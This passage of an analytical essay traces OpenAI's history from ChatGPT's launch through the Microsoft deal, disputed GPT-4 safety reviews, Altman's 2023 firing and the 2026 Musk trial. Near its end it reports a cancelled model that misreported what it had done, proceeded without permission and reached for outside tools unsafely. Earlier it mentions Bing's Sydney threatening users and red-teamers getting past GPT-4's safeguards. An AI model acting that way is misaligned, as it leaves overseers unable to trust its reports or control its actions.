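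The case for notifying the board, for which a two-line email would have been enough, is stronger than either allows. Developers using the API had to go through OpenAI's application review, while ChatGPT opened the model to anyone with an email address, for conversation about anything. The technology was eight months old, but this was a new way of distributing it. If Reuters is right, Altman also brought the launch forward to beat a competitor. OpenAI's charter said that it wanted to avoid a race, and the directors were there to uphold the charter, so a decision to race concerned them whatever model was involved.

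None of this makes the silence a breach of a safety procedure. OpenAI guidelines from December 2023, more than a year after ChatGPT's launch, set out the board's power to hold back a release that management considered safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). The guidelines dealt with extreme risks from the company's most powerful models, so they might not have covered ChatGPT on GPT-3.5.

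### A million users, then a code red

Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days, ten times the highest bet for the whole week. Facebook had taken ten months to reach a million. Altman said in January that he would have expected about a tenth of the attention it received.

By February people were quoting a figure of 100 million users, which contributed a good deal to ChatGPT's reputation as the fastest-growing consumer application in history. The figure was an outside estimate based on data from SimilarWeb, which estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. Two people with knowledge of OpenAI's own numbers gave the press a much lower count of more than 30 million users after two months, with about five million visits a day. That was still an extraordinary number of users for a company of around 300 people. Willison thought the lower figure was more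 reliable, and he was probably right, though the two figures may have measured different things.

New users crashed the servers day after day. Altman told Thompson that launching with a weaker model than GPT-4 had been lucky, because GPT-4 would have drawn even more users when OpenAI could barely keep the system running. He said that over the next six months OpenAI went from "basically not a company to a whole big company". It moved quickly to charge for ChatGPT, and in mid-January it opened a waiting list for a paid version that businesses could build into their own products.

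Competitors hurried as well. Google, which made about 60 percent of its revenue from search, reportedly declared a "code red". In early February it announced its own chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude, a few months after ChatGPT. If the Reuters account is correct, Anthropic gained less time than its founders had hoped by holding back the version it had trained in early 2022, because the rumour that the model existed was enough to prompt OpenAI to act.

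### Microsoft's $10 billion

In January 2023 Microsoft announced that it would invest more in OpenAI. Kahn, who obtained documents setting out the terms, put the amount at up to $10 billion. With its earlier investments, including $2 billion not made public until that month, this brought Microsoft's total to $13 billion.

Under the agreement, OpenAI's first investors would get their original money back before anyone else. Microsoft would then take 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion. After that, its share would drop to 49 percent until it had made $92 billion in profit. The other investors and the employees would also receive 49 percent, up to about $150 billion. Once these caps were reached, the shares would pass to the nonprofit.

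For Microsoft to recover $13 billion at 75 percent of profits, OpenAI would have to earn about $17 billion. For Microsoft to make another $92 billion at 49 percent, OpenAI would have to earn a further $188 billion. The nonprofit would therefore not receive Microsoft's share until profits had passed roughly $205 billion, and in the meantime the two 49 percent shares would leave it very little.

OpenAI had no profits to divide. It had projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022, against costs of about $545 million, three quarters of which went on computing and data. (Kahn gives the $545 million as the net loss, which seems to leave out the revenue.) ChatGPT added to the costs, since each exchange cost OpenAI a few cents and users paid nothing. But it also gave the company a basis for forecasting revenue, which the documents put at $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024.

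OpenAI was already raising money when ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have been the sole cause of the deal. But it changed what investors thought they were buying. Venture capital firms scrambled for the shares that OpenAI's employees and founders were selling in a separate offer, even though Microsoft would receive profits before the firms did. The offer valued the company at a reported $29 billion.

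### The company nobody had planned

Hagey told TWiT that she hadn't foreseen OpenAI becoming a consumer company. Altman likewise told Thompson that when OpenAI and Microsoft became partners in 2019, no one expected OpenAI to become one of the giant consumer companies, and that he had wanted to run a research laboratory. Copywriting was the only trade in which customers had built a real business on GPT-3.

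This only partly supports Hagey's view that OpenAI stumbled into the commercial turn to some extent. Altman had wanted a chatbot for years, and some of his staff were already working on a "super-assistant" before ChatGPT. They had planned a product but hadn't expected an audience of that size, or the competition with Microsoft, their main investor, that came with it.

ChatGPT's audience kept growing, reaching 900 million people a week in March 2026, according to Stellar Moments. By September, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Thompson (2026) and Brockman were discussing whether having a billion users might be a disadvantage. OpenAI now gets much of its revenue from people who pay for ChatGPT, but it still loses money. In courtroom notes from May 2026, Lopatto (2026) records Altman testifying that the company had raised about $175 billion and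 Taylor testifying that it was "decidedly not profitable".

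## GPT-4, the safety reviews and the firing of Altman, December 2022 to November 2023

By the end of 2022 OpenAI had a much stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT. It had also created a joint safety board with Microsoft, also known as the Deployment Safety Board, to decide whether such models were safe to release. Hagey and Jin described the board in their 2023 profile of Altman. Its members included Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The board reviewed OpenAI's models and new features, and could roll back either company's releases if it considered them too dangerous.

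The joint safety board was separate from the nonprofit board, which could dismiss Altman. The nonprofit's directors relied on managers to tell them what the safety board had approved. Altman sat on both boards, so he was well placed to know about the approvals and tell the other directors.

Altman's case for iterative deployment depended on a committee like this, which could check each release beforehand and withdraw it afterward. In testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, he described a series of releases from GPT-2 in 2019 to ChatGPT. OpenAI released one of them, the image generator DALL·E 2, first as a research preview and only later as an API.

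Altman also said that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 until March 2023 to run more safety tests. But when OpenAI released the model, Microsoft confirmed that the Bing chatbot it had presented in February already ran on GPT-4. The public therefore first had contact with the model through Bing, while OpenAI was still holding back its own product for the extra testing.

The outside directors knew little about GPT-4. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz describes working as a red-teamer, someone who tries to make a model misbehave before its release. He found that the board was unaware of the ways around GPT-4's safeguards and had not tried the model before its early release. This is awkward for the directors, because using the model would have given them information that didn't depend on Altman's word.

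### Three enhancements, one approval

Hagey's excerpt from *The Optimist* describes three times the safety reviews went wrong. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt, calls "somewhat controversial". Helen Toner later found that the safety board had approved only one.

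In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the *New Yorker*. According to Gizmodo, it describes the same episode and says the discrepancy was discovered when a director asked for documentation of the approvals. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* adds, from Farrow's own summary, that the director was Toner and that the unapproved features were the most controversial ones.

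Documents are better evidence of who approved what than recollections are, but they can't prove that Altman meant to deceive anyone. He might have confused a pending approval with a finished one, though that is less plausible for a member of the committee than for an executive who had heard the news secondhand. Toner didn't regard it as an isolated mistake. In May 2024 she said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on multiple occasions, according to the New York Post's *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO*.

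### The test in India

Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India before the model's release, without approval from the joint safety board it had helped to create. Hagey reports that Altman did not tell the directors about this breach. Mowshowitz goes further and writes that Altman "allowed" the test.

When a former OpenAI employee made the claim in the *New York Times* in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman first said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. After publication, he confirmed that some small tests had used an early version of the model, and that the safety board had approved them only after they had taken place. The central fact is harder to dispute here than in the other two episodes, because the company responsible has admitted it.

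The test was for a version of Bing's chatbot known internally as Sydney. In February 2023, after the public launch, Sydney became notorious for threatening users and declaring its love for a journalist. Mowshowitz argues that the damage may be permanent, because later models learn from an internet full of reports about Sydney. But most of those reports came from the public launch, not the Indian test. The stronger argument is that a proper review of the test might have revealed the chatbot's behaviour while few people were using it.

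The Indian test came up again in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, and *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists it among the red flags that led to Altman's firing. According to SarkariForms's account of the testimony, Tasha McCauley, another former director, accused Altman of misstating legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo before "its launch in India". This account probably combines two episodes, since GPT-4 Turbo came out about a year after the Indian test.

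### The legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in early November 2023. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not have to go through the joint safety board. Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, said he had not told Altman that.

In the *New Yorker*'s version, as Gizmodo relays it, Kwon told Murati he was "confused where sam got that impression", which is milder than a flat denial and leaves room for a misunderstanding. Murati's video deposition, which the court played in May 2026, left less room for one. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth about the legal advice. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI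 CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as saying that she had checked with Kwon, and that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". The deposition concerned a new model, which *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the *New Yorker*.

Murati also testified that she made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, AI Directory reports. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who appeared as an expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had lied about the need for one. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. If Murati is right, the review took place, and only the charge of making a false statement remains.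 That would still be serious, because the model would probably have skipped the review if Murati had not called or messaged a lawyer.

Most of the evidence for this episode comes from Murati. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, included it in his memo to the outside directors, with screenshots she had given him. Questioned under oath in October 2025, he said he had never asked Kwon about it and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He said he had believed Murati and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Hagey's excerpt, the memo, the *New Yorker*'s account of the memo and Murati's deposition are therefore not four independent confirmations. Kwon's reply is the best independent support. Murati now runs a rival AI company, which gives her a motive to discredit Altman, but in 2023 she wanted him to remain chief executive.

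Altman answered in general terms in court. He disagreed with testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). The jury did not have to decide whether he had misled anyone about the reviews, because it found that Musk had sued too late. Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

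### How the complaints reached the board

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before it happened. It wasn't feasible while most directors were friendly to Altman. The board once had nine members, but three of Altman's allies left and nobody replaced them, which Mowshowitz regards as a remarkable blunder on Altman's part. By the autumn of 2023 only six directors remained, including Altman and Greg Brockman.

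The three outside directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to support his complaints. He sent them a 52-page memo as a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks and thought Altman would make the discussions disappear if he learned of them. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman on November 17. They said almost nothing about their reasons, largely to protect Murati as a source. According to Hagey, they didn't explain their reasons even to Murati, whom they had asked to become interim chief executive.

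The directors lost Murati's support because of this silence. She pressed them for a fuller justification and feared that the company would fall apart, Khaleej Times reports. Toner later called Murati "remarkably passive" and complained that she seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the firing, according to The Verge Today. Employees threatened in a letter to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley gave up their seats.

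Lawyers asked Sutskever about two sentences in Hagey's excerpt, for which he had not spoken to her. He confirmed that he had been waiting for a moment when the board could replace Altman. But he corrected her statement that he had expected the employees to cheer, saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Hagey had the course of events right but overstated what Sutskever expected, which is a common risk when a reporter reconstructs someone's thoughts from other people's accounts.

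### Safety, commerce or candour

Mowshowitz reads Hagey's evidence as a case of ordinary dishonesty by a chief executive. Much of it supports him, and people can object to Altman's conduct whatever they think about the dangers of AI. In Mowshowitz's view, the worst item is that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board, when McCauley had said no such thing. Altman had also not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's investment fund, an arrangement he called temporary and made for tax reasons. He promised both Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct the company's research. After Murati criticized his management, he brought the head of human resources to their private meetings until Murati said she would not take her complaints to the board.

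OpenAI's new board reached a compatible conclusion in March 2024, after an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and said that concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances had not prompted it. It also said that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The new directors had reasons to calm things down, and they published only a summary. But Toner, who has no such reasons, gives a similar explanation. Ortutay and O'Brien quote her testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. Since both sides agree that trust was the issue, it is hard to argue that the directors fired Altman to stop a particular dangerous product.

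Yet the directors were probably worried about more than a difficult manager. Candour mattered to them because of what OpenAI was building. McCauley joined the board because she thought its structure could resist pressure from investors, and that structure only worked if managers kept the directors informed. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". During the weekend after the firing, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi" (The Verge Today). Even the lie about McCauley began with an academic paper in which Toner had praised Anthropic's approach to safety and implicitly criticized OpenAI's. By Sutskever's recollection, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, and Toner told executives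 that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission.

The disagreement looks larger than it is because the word "safety" is loose, as Hagey has remarked. The firing was about safety if the word includes the directors' ability to find out whether anyone had checked the models, and the three episodes were among their best evidence on that point. It was not about safety if the word means only that a specific model was likely to hurt people. Commerce is harder to establish as a motive, because a company can rush its products and still tell its directors the truth. Microsoft's test in India and the attempt to spare GPT-4 Turbo a review do both look like products moving faster than procedures, as Dario Amodei's group had feared years earlier.

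Mowshowitz considers Hagey's opening scene, a dinner with Peter Thiel, misleading. Thiel claimed there that effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good and takes the risks of AI seriously, had convinced half of OpenAI. Mowshowitz calls this false but allows that it could help explain what Altman did, because a chief executive who expects safety advocates to destroy his company has a motive to withhold information from them and push one of them off the board. The scene belongs in the story as an account of Altman's fears, though probably not at the beginning.

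Later departures from OpenAI bear on what the firing changed, though they don't settle what caused it. Jan Leike, who jointly led the team working on how to control AI far more capable than people, left in May 2024. He said management had not given his team the resources it had promised. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI then disbanded the team. Rosie Campbell, another former safety employee, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience in safety.

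### Could a nonprofit control investors' money?

Hagey concludes that a nonprofit's control over outside investors' money is unstable. In November 2023 the directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the decision last. Microsoft had invested billions and the employees' shares depended on the company's survival. Neither group had to accept the directors' judgement about the mission, because they could leave or threaten to leave.

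The directors' mistakes weaken Hagey's explanation but don't refute it. OpenAI's structure made a successful dismissal difficult, and the mistakes made it much harder. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and Mowshowitz believes that OpenAI could have carried on under another chief executive if Altman had not been prepared to destroy it. Better preparation might well have kept Murati on the directors' side, but investors and employees would still have had an interest in getting back the person they trusted to make the company valuable.

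OpenAI next responded to the problem by changing its structure. Fortune (2025) reports that in April 2025, when twelve former employees backed Musk's case in a court filing, the company said its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that it was turning only the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. It completed the conversion that October, and Musk asked the court to unwind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman argued in his defence at the trial that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money. Campbell countered that enormous computing power, though needed for commercial products, was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

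Schizer testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in both the 2023 Microsoft deal and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it received in return. His opinion rested on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume, and he estimated that he had earned at least $300,000 from the case. Microsoft's lawyer, Randall Jackson, replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more.

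Neither man's point fully answers Hagey's, which concerns power more than wealth. The restructuring is mixed evidence for her view. It removed the limits on investors' returns, so the part of the old arrangement that restrained investors did prove unstable. But the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors. If those directors ever want to stop a profitable release that worries them, they will face investors with more to lose than those of 2023.

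### The model OpenAI did not release

Maxwell Zeff reported a decision of the opposite kind in the *Journal* on September 28, 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) says OpenAI had planned to launch a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release after safety tests. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help, but it did worse on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what people want from it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t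 Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI always puts a launch ahead of its safety tests. In 2022 and 2023 directors had to find out on their own that approvals were missing, whereas in 2026 a manager described a model's failings to a newspaper. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason for the decision, since customers have little use for a program that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. Zeff notes that the decision followed a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue across the industry. OpenAI said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.
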